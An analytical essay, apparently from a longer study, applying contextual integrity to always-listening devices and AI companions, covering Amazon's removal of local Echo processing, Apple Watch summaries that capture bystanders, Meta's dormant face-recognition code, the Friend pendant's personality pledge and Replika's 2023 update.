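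Under that setting, Amazon receives the audio and deletes it after processing the request. It keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation, unless the user deletes it sooner. It also deletes the household's voice IDs, so Alexa can no longer recognise who is speaking. The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) describes this as a second lost privacy feature, because refusing storage now meant giving up personalisation. This second loss also affected devices other than the three models.

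### What changed, parameter by parameter

| Parameter | With the old setting | After 28 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The Echo | The Echo |
| Recipient | Amazon for the transcript; nobody outside the home for the voice | Amazon for both |
| Subject | Whoever speaks once the device wakes | The same |
| Information type | The words of a command | The words and the recorded voice, with any background speech |
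| Transmission principle | The owner has chosen to keep audio at home | Sending audio is a condition of using the speaker by voice |

A voice recording can reveal more than a transcript, including who is speaking, how they feel and who else is in the room, so a false wake exposes more than before. The change in transmission principle seems even more serious, because it replaced a choice with a requirement. Apthorpe and colleagues' respondents found information flows acceptable with consent, but they were probably not thinking of an owner whose only alternative was to stop talking to a speaker they had paid for.

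Other members of the household had even less say. Someone who had accepted an Echo in a shared kitchen because it kept voice recordings in the home got no email about the change, since the email went only to account holders who had the setting switched on.

This is a clear prima facie violation of contextual integrity. Three of the five parameters changed, whereas comparing them showed no difference when the provider rewrote the instructions of Daniel's companion. Alexa's advice did not change on 28 March, so this was not a value change, but Amazon used the same power to alter a product remotely after people had arranged their lives around it.

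### Testing Amazon's defence

Amazon gave two reasons. It said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting and that it was concentrating on the privacy controls "that our customers use most". It also said that the new features needed its servers.

The first reason is weak. Most customers could not have used the setting, because it existed on only three models, in one country and one language. Even 0.03% may be a fair number of people, since it amounts to 30,000 for every hundred million customers. Low use also doesn't prove that people were content with cloud processing. Schönherr and colleagues cite a survey of 116 smart speaker users in which almost half did not know that the company stored their recordings, so they had no reason to look for a way to avoid it. The change affected the people who had found the setting and had shown most clearly that they wanted their recordings to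 stay at home.

The second reason is stronger. A smart speaker has too little computing power to run a large language model, as Iqbal acknowledges. The first-generation Echo used about half of its processor just to listen for the wake word. Hardware like that could not run Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+.

However, a language model can work from text, and the three Echo models could already transcribe speech and send the text. Alexa+ also accepts typed requests, so it can respond without audio. Amazon might reply that its servers transcribe more accurately, or that tone of voice helps Alexa respond well. These would be reasons to offer cloud processing, but Amazon could still have let owners decline it if they valued privacy more. It could also have kept the old setting for people who did not want Alexa+ at all.

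Cost is a more convincing explanation. Popular Science cites a Wall Street Journal figure that Alexa has lost Amazon $25 billion, and maintaining a separate speech recogniser for a small group is expensive. WashU adds that Amazon wants to use voice commands to train Alexa+, which would give it another reason to want the audio on its servers. Iqbal's main complaint is the lack of transparency about what happens to the recordings, and he points to Apple as more selective about what it sends to the cloud. Even when processing requires a server, the server can be designed to limit what its operator sees, as Apple's Private Cloud Compute attempts to do.

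Owners still had one control that did not depend on Amazon's cloud. Amazon says that the button on top of an Echo cuts the power to the microphones. If so, the button is a firmer limit than the wake word. But *Blackout and Obfuscator* (Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues, 2018), an interview study of 30 people in 24 households, found that users considered the mute button inconvenient and that some did not trust it. The researchers showed them two alternatives, a remote-controlled plug and an ultrasound jammer that looked like a decorated candle holder. An earlier version of the jammer was a small cage with a door, but people who tried it worried that shutting the door would mark them out as privacy-conscious. All of these devices work by stopping Alexa from hearing anything, so they do not let owners use Alexa while keeping their voice recordings at home, as the old setting did.

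### Alexa+ in late 2026

Alexa+ is now widely available. All Amazon Prime members get it free and can use it on Echo devices, tablets, the phone app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Amazon advertises in *Alexa+ at your fingertips* that the assistant keeps the context of a conversation across devices. This brings it closer to a companion, since a remark in the kitchen can inform an answer on a laptop.

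Joining Alexa+ also weakens the protection that the wake word provides. It turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people keep talking without repeating the wake word and, on some devices, interrupt Alexa. A light shows when the device is listening in this way. The mode makes conversation more natural, but it gives less protection to a guest who speaks just after the user's request. Users can turn the mode off, though they have to know that joining turned it on.

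Users can also choose Alexa's personality, although Amazon controls what Alexa recommends. *How to change Amazon Alexa's voice and personality* (Godwin, 2026) explains how to change the personality by voice or in the app. Begeek's *Amazon donne enfin un nouveau ton à Alexa* (2026) lists up to eight voices, depending on the country, and styles that include brief, relaxed, warm and more provocative. According to Begeek, the choice doesn't affect the accuracy of Alexa's answers or what Alexa can do.

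This division matters because Amazon also sells products. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) recounts an exchange at the Japanese launch of Alexa+ in October 2026. A manager asked Alexa what she needed for a mountain hike, and its list included rainwear. When she asked for a recommendation, Alexa searched for products and put the one she picked into her shopping cart. The service also remembers users' preferences. If Amazon later changed how Alexa selects rainwear to favour products that earn it more, the voice and manner the user had chosen would stay the same.

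## Apple Watch and Meta glasses: recording people who have not agreed

The Echo normally waits for a wake word, but two features that Apple announced for its watches in September 2026 do not. Live Rewind shows the wearer a transcript of the last 15 seconds of nearby speech. Siri Recap listens through the day and summarizes the conversations it picks up. Wearers would not confide much in either feature, but both listen the way an always-on companion does, through a familiar product whose settings the people nearby cannot access.

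### What the watch hears and keeps

Both features are off by default. Apple limits them to adults using English on an Apple Watch Series 12 or Ultra 4 paired with an iPhone 16 or newer. It does not offer them in China or, at first, in the European Union. They arrived in the first developer beta of watchOS 27.3 at the start of November (Six Colors, *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta*, 2026). *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (Espósito, 2026) still listed them as forthcoming on 22 November, and they remained in beta in early December.

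When the wearer double-presses the dial on the side of the watch, Live Rewind can show what people said before the press. This is possible only because the watch was already listening. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch’s new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes Apple's explanation that sound passes through a buffer where new audio continually replaces old. The buffer sits in a "Secure Exclave", an isolated part of the chip that, according to Apple, neither apps nor the company can read.

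For Siri Recap, a small model on the watch first checks whether anyone is speaking. If so, the watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the iPhone, which transcribes it inside its own Secure Exclave. The phone then cuts the transcript to less than half its length by dropping filler and signs of tone. It sends the shortened text to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers designed so that Apple cannot read what they process. The servers write the summary and send it back. The table shows what happens to each item, according to Apple.

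| Item | Where it goes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | Secure Exclaves in the watch and phone | Until processing ends |
| Shortened transcript | Apple's servers | While they write the summary |
| Siri Recap summary | The wearer's devices, with encrypted copies in iCloud | Up to 7 days with automatic deletion, or longer if the wearer saves it |
| Live Rewind text | The watch display | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it |

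Apple says that the features make no audio recordings. Critics dispute the word "recordings" because the watch captures sound before deleting it. Things That Caught My Attention's *What does recording even mean?* (2026) argues that whether this technically counts as recording matters less than the change from passing speech to lasting text. In contextual integrity terms, that changes the type of information, whether or not any audio survives.

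Apple also says that Siri Recap favours conversations the wearer is taking part in, using signals such as how long people speak and how clearly the watch picks up their words. It pauses when the wearer listens to something through paired headphones. Apple designed it to leave out financial data and some other sensitive details, but warns that this filtering can fail.

### A reporter's weekend with Siri Recap

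In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (2026), 404 Media reporter Joseph Cox describes wearing a Series 12 with beta software over the Thanksgiving weekend, with Siri Recap set to run all day. In a café, he chatted with a barista who did not know about the watch. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included how the barista had bought a video game at a discount.

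Cox then sat in a corner and typed while the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers about their holiday plans, what some friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of this. At home, the watch had summarised a therapy session that his partner was having, along with some of the partner's phone call from a different room.

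When Cox asked Apple about the conversations he was not part of, it repeated lines from its website, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). The feature summarises whatever is most audible to the wearer, so in a quiet lecture hall it summarises the lecturer. Apple's reply suggests that the watch was working roughly as intended. A rule that favours the wearer's own conversation applies only when two conversations compete. Cox was silent, so he had no conversation to favour, and a barista talking across a counter is much like a lecturer.

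One reporter's weekend with the watch shows that it can record people who have not agreed, in ordinary places and despite Apple's safeguards. It does not show how often this happens, because that would require counting the nearby conversations the watch ignored. The all-day setting made such recordings more likely than a working-hours schedule would have. Apple may still change the software before the full release.

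Cox's test is also weak evidence of what the strangers said. His partner told him that the therapy summary was inaccurate, and Cox found errors in other summaries. He could not check the café summary from memory because he had not followed those conversations. But inaccuracy does little to protect the people recorded. A false summary of a therapy session is still about a real person, who may never learn that it exists and so cannot correct it.

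Other testers had related problems. Victoria Song of The Verge found that her watch summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her life. Her explanation, relayed in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026), is that Siri Recap does not learn the wearer's voice, so it struggles to tell when the wearer is in a conversation. If she is right about the cause, Cox's results were probably not a fluke.

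### The wearer's consent and everyone else's

Apple Watch wearers choose whether to turn on Siri Recap, can restrict it to certain hours or places, and can edit or delete every summary. The barista could do none of these things. To protect him, Apple mainly relies on design choices, such as leaving out speakers' names, and on asking wearers to "consider those around you" when a conversation might be private.

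What the barista said could reach both Apple and the wearer. If Apple's servers work as described, Apple learns nothing about him, which is a real improvement on a companion that sends transcripts to its maker. But encryption does not limit what the wearer learns. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a writer who recovers data from Apple devices for a living expresses respect for the engineering but doubts that any chip could fix this part of the problem.

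Even a companion that hides everything from its provider can record things its owner never noticed, which a diarist cannot do. Cox's watch gave him details from conversations he had ignored. Customers in a café accept that a stranger might overhear a sentence or two, but they rely on the stranger's lack of interest and poor memory. The watch removes both protections, even if no company reads what it records.

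Summarising the therapy session is a more serious breach. A client speaks to a therapist in confidence, and the client's partner may be one of the main topics. A summary on the partner's watch gives the information to someone the client may have had particular reason to exclude. Cox could not authorise this by turning on Siri Recap, because he had no right to waive the client's confidentiality.

Asking everyone within earshot for permission is impractical in a café, so designers have looked for measures that could substitute for a bystander's consent.

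### Lights, announcements and missing names

A light or a sound can tell people that a device is listening. Live Rewind plays a chime, even when the watch is in silent mode, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol on the display. But the chime sounds when the wearer presses the dial, after the 15 seconds of speech, so people who hear it can complain but it is too late to hold back what they said. Bot Mutiny reports that people in Cox's test sometimes missed the chime, and that Siri Recap gives people nearby no warning.

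A clearer signal would still depend on the wearer's honesty. Meta's smart glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, mentions modders who physically disable it. A light on an all-day recorder would also soon become as easy to ignore as a security camera, because it would always be on, whereas an Echo's light comes on only at certain moments.

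Telling people about the device works better among friends. If Daniel says that his watch is taking notes, Ruth can ask him to turn it off or save her news for another day. Siri Recap notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts, which can remind a considerate wearer to tell others. The barista would have had less choice, since he could hardly refuse to serve a customer. Cox never spoke to most of the people whose plans he learned. A software update can also change how the device works and make an earlier announcement wrong.

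Apple relies heavily on leaving out speakers' identities. Its summaries do not show who said what or even label voices as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", though a name spoken aloud may remain. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* (2026) contrasts this with gadgets that record whole conversations. Leaving out identities would help if a summary reached a stranger, but it does little to protect people from the wearer, who usually knows who was in the room. Cox, for example, could tell whose therapy session he was reading about without a label.

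Summaries without speaker labels can also be misleading. If Ruth mentions her drinking and Daniel mentions his new job, Daniel could read the summary months later and be unsure who said which. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) similarly found, after two weeks of testing, that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness.

### Capturing only the owner's voice

A companion could instead discard everyone's speech except its owner's. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes CONCORD, a system built at Stony Brook University and Microsoft Research to do this. A model on the owner's phone compares each two-second stretch of sound with the owner's voice and keeps only the matches. On a Samsung phone, processing takes about 8% of the audio's length.

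The result is a transcript of half a conversation. CONCORD first uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to try to fill the gaps from the owner's location, calendar and earlier remarks. The model then checks whether important details are still missing, such as the dose of a medicine or the time of a meeting. If so, the owner's assistant sends a query to the other person's assistant, which has been recording only that person. The second assistant answers or declines based on how sensitive the detail is and how close the two people seem from the way they talk.

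| Apparent relationship | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Share | Share | Share |
| Social | Share | Ask the owner first | Withhold |
| Professional | Ask the owner first | Withhold | Withhold |

Srivastava and colleagues tested the voice filter on 232 YouTube videos with several speakers. It accepted 0.8% of the segments it should have rejected. With a new segment every 1.5 seconds, an hour of continuous talk by other people would leave about 19 two-second snippets in the owner's transcript. The filter also missed about 12% of the owner's own speech, which the researchers accepted in order to exclude other people. They also report a true-positive rate of 99.2%, but this cannot describe the same setting, because a filter that misses about 12% of the owner's speech catches only about 88%.

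The study tested CONCORD's later steps on about 5,700 two-person conversations written by a language model. CONCORD found 91.4% of the missing details and judged the relationship correctly 96% of the time. It withheld information in 97% of the cases where it should have, and shared it in 86% of the cases where sharing was appropriate. Newer language models might well improve these figures. But real conversations are messier than generated ones and often involve more than two people, so the voice filter's results are more convincing.

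That filter would have prevented most of what happened to Cox. He said nothing during the other customers' conversations or, presumably, the therapy session, so there would have been only stray snippets to summarise. Unlike Siri Recap, the design requires the device to learn its owner's voice. But the owner can agree to a voice profile and benefits from the product, so it seems fair that the loss of privacy should fall on the owner instead of the bystanders.

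Owner-only capture does not suit every purpose. Someone who is hard of hearing may want Live Rewind to catch what another person said. Owner-only capture also keeps other people's voices out of the recording but not their private information, which the owner may repeat. If Daniel tells Ruth that he is glad the therapy is helping, his companion records her news because he said it aloud.

The exchange between assistants creates another risk. Ruth's assistant would answer questions about her health without asking her if it classed Daniel as intimate, but would withhold the answers if it classed him as a social contact. Its provider writes these rules and could change them. Moving friends up one row in the table would disclose confidences to them without any new recording. This would be a value change in the companion that was supposed to protect her.

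### Face recognition in Meta's app

An update to Meta's smart glasses can affect bystanders even more directly. In June 2026, Buchodi reported that the glasses' Android companion app contained three face-recognition models (*Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*). When Buchodi ran a test photo through the app's code, the code detected the face, converted it into a list of 2,048 numbers and compared the list with an index on the phone. On a match, the phone displayed the notice "Person Recognized".

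The system was not active for ordinary users. Buchodi had to start it directly, a screen that the notice should have opened was missing, and Meta did not appear to be sending identities to the test account. Buchodi concluded that the system was in place but "gated by Meta".

WIRED reported on the same code, which Meta called NameTag internally. According to Horne, WIRED found that Meta had added core components as early as January. Techopedia describes unreleased text in the app that invited users to "remember the people you met".

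Meta replied that it was only exploring the technology and had released no such feature. It said it had not decided whether to release one and was not building a central database of faces. In *Meta Strips Facial Recognition Code From Smart Glasses App After Public Outcry*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) accuse Meta of quietly embedding the code in millions of phones and then quietly backing down. In *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, Constantin (2026) puts the number of phones at 50 million and reports that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED discovered it. Constantin also reports that Meta had said the software "does not exist".

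Meta's statement was accurate if it meant a feature that customers could use, but false if it meant the code, since Buchodi had run it. The code shows that much of the work on NameTag was done. It does not prove that Meta had decided to launch the feature, because software companies often ship unfinished features switched off. Meta's promise about a central database answers only part of the objection. A stranger on a train may be glad that Meta holds no record of her face, but she could still object to the man opposite learning her name from his glasses.

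Suppose Ruth had got used to a friend's glasses because they only took photos and videos. Activating NameTag could have let the same glasses recognise her in a crowd. The friend might have seen a notice in the app, but Ruth would have received none, and anything she had agreed to earlier would not have covered being recognised. Meta removed the code in a June update, under pressure from reporters and campaigners, but it distributes the recognition models through its own delivery system and could send them to phones again.

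## The Friend pendant: constant listening and a personality chosen by its maker

Friend, a start-up run by its founder Avi Schiffmann, markets its listening pendant as "your closest confidant". Few people confide in a watch or a pair of glasses, though these may also overhear a great deal. Schiffmann wrote the character that the pendant's first owners talked to, and later softened it. When the company relaunched the pendant in July 2026, it pledged on its website not to make certain changes.

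### The pendant and its owners

The pendant, also called Friend, is a plastic disc just under two inches across that hangs from a cord. According to The Gadgeteer's *Friend AI Pendant Gets a Voice, and the Price Jumps to $249* (2026), it has a single microphone, no wake word, and a battery the company rates at up to 15 hours. It works with an iPhone app, and a language model writes the replies. Owners can press the disc to ask for an answer, but the companion also comments unprompted.

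Roytburg (2025), in *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about*, describes wearing the pendant for two weeks. While she was talking with a friend about the friend's trouble at work, the pendant texted Roytburg to ask how she coped with the manager and the vice-president, as though they were her own. It also caught only fragments of the phone call in which her relationship ended.

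| | 2024 design | 2025 pendant | July 2026 pendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $99 (preorder) | $129 | $249 |
| Replies | Text | Text | Text and speech |
| Reported model | Claude 3.5 | Gemini | Gemini |
| Character | Supportive and validating | Modelled on Schiffmann, then softened | Random and fixed |
| Subscription | None | None | About $10 a month for memory beyond 30 days |

Few people have owned a Friend pendant. Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*, reports that by the start of October 2025 the company had sold about 3,000, shipped 1,000 and taken in roughly $348,000 in revenue. It had spent $1 million on advertising in the New York subway alone. Gizmodo's *Embattled AI Startup 'Friend' Pivots to Website* cites an investor update from late September 2025, in which Schiffmann reported that 434 people had activated a pendant by sending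 it at least one message. Duffy (2025), in the CNN podcast *Trying out Friend, the Viral AI Necklace*, puts sales at around 5,000 by early November. Schiffmann also claimed 200,000 users for a free chatbot on the company's website, counting anyone who had typed "Hi".

### A model that the company can replace

The investor-research site Sacra describes an early design that sent audio clips to Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and the technology writer Siegler also mentioned Claude when the company opened orders in 2024. By October 2025 the pendant used Google's Gemini. The company only began shipping that summer, so it probably switched suppliers before most buyers had a companion that the change could affect.

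It is less clear which model the 2026 relaunch uses. The Gadgeteer names Gemini again, while Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* mentions only "updated AI models". Neither reports whether the company also switched the pendants it had already sold. It could easily have done so, because the model runs on a supplier's servers and owners would not have to install anything. Schiffmann also has a reason to look for cheaper models. He told Roytburg that it costs him "an unfathomable amount of money" when people use the product.

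A new model from the same supplier might change only how the companion behaves. A model from a different supplier would also mean sending the companion's memories of old conversations to another company whenever they were relevant to a reply. Contextual integrity already covers this change of recipient.

### Terms of service that permit more than the company does

Roytburg compared the company's terms of service with what Schiffmann told her about them in autumn 2025.

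| What the terms provide | What Schiffmann said |
|---|---|
| The company may passively record audio and video and collect facial and voice data | The pendant listens in order to tell speakers apart |
| It may use this data to train AI | "We're not doing it yet" |
| Disputes go to arbitration in San Francisco, with no jury trial or class action | The company will probably be sued one day |

Schiffmann called the terms "a bit extreme" and said this was deliberate, so that a team of three would not have to keep paying lawyers to revise them. This is believable, and there is no evidence that the company has trained a model on anyone's conversations. But owners have agreed in advance to a long list of uses, and they can learn which of these the company has begun only from Schiffmann's interviews. The terms also permit video recording, although the pendant has no camera. If the company sold a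 version with a camera, or decided to start training, owners would already have consented.

Schiffmann has made firmer promises elsewhere. He told Roytburg that he does not plan to sell users' data or train models on it. He also told Duffy that protesters in New York had persuaded him to sign a document promising never to sell Friend to big technology companies for surveillance. Even if he is sincere, his plans can change, and a pendant's owner could hardly enforce a promise he made to protesters.

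His other assurance is technical. In 2024, MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* reported that memories stayed on the necklace and nothing went to cloud servers. Schiffmann later told Duffy that the data is in the cloud "in a sense", but encrypted through the device. He compares the pendant to a YubiKey, a small hardware key for logging in to accounts. Smashing the pendant destroys the key and makes the stored memories unreadable. He said he cannot read them either, because he does not have the owner's pendant. He designed it this way partly to avoid a subpoena if a wearer committed a crime. He also said he had paid professional hackers $30,000 to try to break in.

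If the encryption works as he describes, it protects stored memories well against a thief who copies Friend's servers. It offers much less protection while the pendant is in use, because Google must receive the relevant text in readable form for Gemini to respond. Friend also writes the software that uses the key, and an update could send the decrypted text somewhere else. Destroying the pendant protects the owner against later access, but the owner loses the companion and everything it remembers.

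### Who chose the personality

When Schiffmann announced the pendant in 2024, he described a supportive and validating companion that was good for brainstorming. Wired's reporters tested it in 2025 and found that it called their meetings boring and made fun of them. Futurism attributes the bad temper to Schiffmann's belief that a moody AI is more engaging. He gave Duffy the same reason for making the companion stubborn, and admitted that he may have modelled it too closely on himself.

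He told Roytburg that he "lobotomized" it after complaints. Her own pendant, which she named Amber, fussed over her whenever she was quiet, and she would have preferred the ruder version. Amber also forgot her name and her favourite colour, but these look more like memory failures than personality changes.

The softer character probably reached people who already wore a pendant. In November 2025 Schiffmann told Duffy that he had essentially written the personality "that everyone is talking to", which suggests one set of instructions served all of them. If so, this was a value change, since a companion that used to contradict its owner now tended to reassure them. He also said he had programmed it to make people "more agentic and confident", because he would like more people to be that way. Many owners may welcome this, but one man's idea of a good character still influenced the advice they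 all received.

Owners of the 2026 pendant get a random voice and personality during setup and cannot change either. Wright (2026), in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*, contrasts this with companies such as OpenAI, which let customers pick from a selection. Random assignment makes it less obvious that the company is choosing, but the company still decides which characters can be assigned. The company's pledge matters because the company can still update those characters and the owner cannot.

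### The pledge not to erase an identity

The company promises never to send a Friend any update that is "intended to erase its identity or fundamentally change who they have become". The pledge appears beside remarks on whether machines are conscious, and Wright reads it as a tacit claim that machines may have a point of view. The promise is in effect made to the companion, and the passage Wright quotes does not mention the person who confided in it or what it may do with what that person said.

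Popa (2026), in *Friend's AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price*, paraphrases the company's commitment as a promise never to push an update that erases who a companion has become. The company's own wording is weaker, because it covers only updates "intended" to have this effect. If the company moved to a cheaper model and every Friend became blander, it could say that it had kept its word because it intended to cut costs. The word "fundamentally" also leaves room for small changes, which can add up to a large one.

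Whether a new model would breach the pledge depends on what identity means. If a companion's identity lies in its model weights, replacing the model erases it, and the company could not keep such a promise for long while it depends on another company's model. If identity lies instead in the persona, the voice and the shared memories, a new model could preserve it, provided the companion still behaved in much the same way. This reading is more practical and probably closer to what owners care about, but it leaves the company to judge how much difference is too much.

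It is harder to judge whether the memory plan breaks the pledge. Without the subscription, a Friend forgets conversations after 30 days. The phrase "who they have become" suggests a character formed by time spent together, and a companion that loses all but the last month would lose much of that. But scheduled forgetting is not an update, and buyers of the 2026 pendant could know about it before they paid. For them, the plan goes against the spirit of the pledge but not its wording. Owners of the earlier pendant would have a stronger complaint if the company imposed the limit on them, because they bought a companion that came without a subscription.

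The 30-day memory limit may even improve privacy. Indefinite storage was one of the least acceptable conditions in the 2018 survey of home devices, and a companion with this limit is closer to a friend with an ordinary memory. If Daniel wore a Friend and did not subscribe, it would forget Ruth's remark about therapy after a month. This helps her only if the company deletes the memory. If Daniel could pay later to get it back, the company would have kept it.

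An owner would find it hard to check any of this. She could save her old messages and ask her Friend the same questions after an update, but the answers might differ anyway, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next and the companion would have learned more about her in the meantime. Because each pendant gets a random personality, she could not easily compare hers with someone else's. Outsiders would need a reliable record of the model and instructions behind each pendant, and other systems have begun to address the technical problem of providing one. Such a record would not show the company's intention, which the pledge depends on. An owner who did find a breach would probably have to take it to arbitration alone, if the terms that Roytburg described still apply.

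An unconditional pledge would not be desirable either. Schiffmann told Duffy that a real relationship needs the possibility of leading someone astray. If one of the random personalities began to encourage a user to harm herself, the company should change it fundamentally and at once, but the pledge, as Wright quotes it, makes no exception for that. The pledge might also allow the company to make the companion recommend products for money while keeping its name, voice and jokes the same. Owners would benefit more from a promise about what the companion may do with what they tell it in confidence than from one about its identity.

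### Why a value change can break the terms of a confidence

There is an argument that such a change can wrong people who have already confided in the companion, even if their data stays where it was. It extends the theory of contextual integrity and has five steps:

1. People disclose things to a recipient in a role, such as doctor, sister or confidant, and the role helps determine what it is appropriate to tell them.
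2. A role depends on dispositions, meaning what its holder tends to do with what they hear. Someone who uses secrets to sell things is no longer acting as a confidant.
3. The terms on which someone confided continue to apply after the conversation ends.
4. The provider can change a companion's dispositions while the companion keeps what people told it earlier.
5. The provider can therefore break the terms of past disclosures by changing the companion, without passing any information to anyone new.

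Schiffmann told Duffy about a woman in her fifties or sixties with a rare blood cancer, who had talked to her Friend about it for months because she felt unable to tell anyone else. Suppose an update makes her companion recommend a clinic that pays the company for referrals. It brings up the clinic on evenings when she sounds frightened, which it can detect from those earlier conversations. She talked to it for companionship, and it now uses what she said to sell to her. The company still holds the same data under the same encryption. The key in the pendant she wears does not protect her, because it unlocks her memories for whatever character the company has installed.

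The step about roles is the easiest to dispute, because an AI companion has no settled role. PYMNTS's *Friend’s Talking Pendant Gives OpenAI’s Screenless Future a Voice* quotes Schiffmann, the founder, describing it as "some kind of confidant, friend, God, not really sure what it is". If even he is unsure, an owner may not know which norms apply. But his company advertises it as a confidant and people confide in it on that basis, so the company cannot fairly claim later that the role was vague.

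The company could also point to its written terms, which permit far more than a confidant would do, and this may be a good legal defence. But under contextual integrity, consent is only one of the conditions that can make a flow of information appropriate, and agreeing to a broad clause about biometric data does little to settle whether a companion may use someone's illness to influence her.

A friend who becomes bitter or religious years after hearing a secret does not breach privacy just by changing. A breach occurs when the listener uses the secret for something their original role ruled out, as when a friend takes a job selling insurance and brings up an old health scare to make a sale. By this standard, Schiffmann probably did no harm when he softened the pendant's personality, since a gentler companion does not use old secrets against anyone. But unlike with a human friend, a provider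 with something to gain can make the change, and for every user at once.

### The objection that no information has moved

A defender of the original theory could reply that contextual integrity is about flows of information, and the woman's information has not gone to anyone new. On this view, the update may be manipulative or disloyal, but calling it a privacy violation would stretch the concept to cover any misuse of knowledge.

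However, some transmission principles already govern what happens to information after it is transferred. If a person hands over a document on condition that the recipient deletes it after use, a recipient who keeps it has broken the condition, even without showing it to anyone else. "Use this only to support me" is the same kind of condition. Few people would say it to a confidant, because the role implies it. Nissenbaum's suggestion in 2019 that the theory might need a parameter for use also supports the view that later use matters. Whether use becomes a sixth parameter or counts as part of the transmission principle, the update breaks a condition under which the woman spoke.

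Information also moves within the system more than the objection assumes. When the software retrieves something the user confided before the update, it now reaches a companion with a different job. This reply is weaker than the one about conditions because it treats the companion as the recipient. People who think of the company as the recipient, as some of the disabled interviewees did, would see the same two companies before and after the update.

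The objection does succeed against a broader version of the argument. If an update made every Friend recommend the same clinic, regardless of what users had told it, the recommendation might be bad advice or covert advertising, but it would not break the terms on which users had shared information.

The argument also applies less well to bystanders. Roytburg's friend was talking to Roytburg and had not accepted the pendant as a listener in any role. The main complaint would be that the companion heard about the job at all. A later change in the companion's values could make this worse, for example if it used the friend's trouble to recommend a recruitment service. But a promise to keep the companion's character unchanged would not make the original flow of information appropriate.

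## Replika's 2023 update and the case against one-sided changes

Friend owners have a written pledge about updates, but users of Replika, a companion app from Luka, had only informal assurances when their companions abruptly stopped taking part in erotic roleplay in February 2023. Many users reacted as though a partner had left them, and researchers have since measured that reaction. Lange uses the update as a main example to argue that a provider's one-sided power over a companion can be wrong even if the provider never abuses it.

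### What Luka changed and what it told users

*Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Luka had 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers by mid-2023. About half of users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Subscribers paid about $70 a year, or $300 for life, for features that included making the companion a partner or spouse. The technology site Motherboard reports that Luka's adverts promoted "spicy selfies".

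*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) dates the main change to 3 February. Companions that had joined in sexual conversations now replied "let's change the subject". Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, and the paper describes the change as Luka's response. But Luka may have planned it earlier. *Replika your money or your wife*, a blog post by giovanh (2023), reports that filtering began to break some features in January.

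The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* mentions users for whom the filters also blocked non-erotic talk about their relationship with the companion. In an undated post about safety, Replika explains that its software sorts every message from the user or the model into one of five classes: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. Staff can also write scripted replies for sensitive topics. With tools like these, Luka could change how every companion handled romance without training a new model.

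Users had little warning. In late January Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had assured them that "we're not taking anything away", according to giovanh. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka issued no statement to prepare them. A week later, the administrator of a Facebook group about Replika said Luka had confirmed it no longer allowed erotic chat. On 12 February Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and were necessary for safety. She also said Luka had never promised adult content. But Prothom Alo's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* quotes her alongside Replika's former head of AI, who said sexting and roleplay were part of the business model.

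On 24 March Luka partly reversed the change. Only users who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". In *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, Tong describes Travis Butterworth, a customer in Denver who switched his companion Lily Rose back at three in the morning. He was delighted, but then began to worry that the developers would forget her as an obsolete model.

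### How users reacted

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika, written by 3,784 people in January and February 2023, and used software to classify them by mood. The number of negative posts per day rose from about 23 before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes, fond memories or tips for getting round the filters. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and updates in general are unlikely to explain the change.

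Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this fivefold rise as part of the first causal evidence that app changes can harm mental health. But the counts are small, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of posts cannot establish causation. Their reading of individual posts is more informative. Of 100 posts that software had labelled sad, 60 connected the sadness to changes in the companion and 40 to losing it altogether.

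To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion stayed the same, and others that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original. In another experiment, 302 users imagined either no change or one of two technical improvements. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn the original companion.

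| Imagined update | Average mourning score |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8.5 |
| No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
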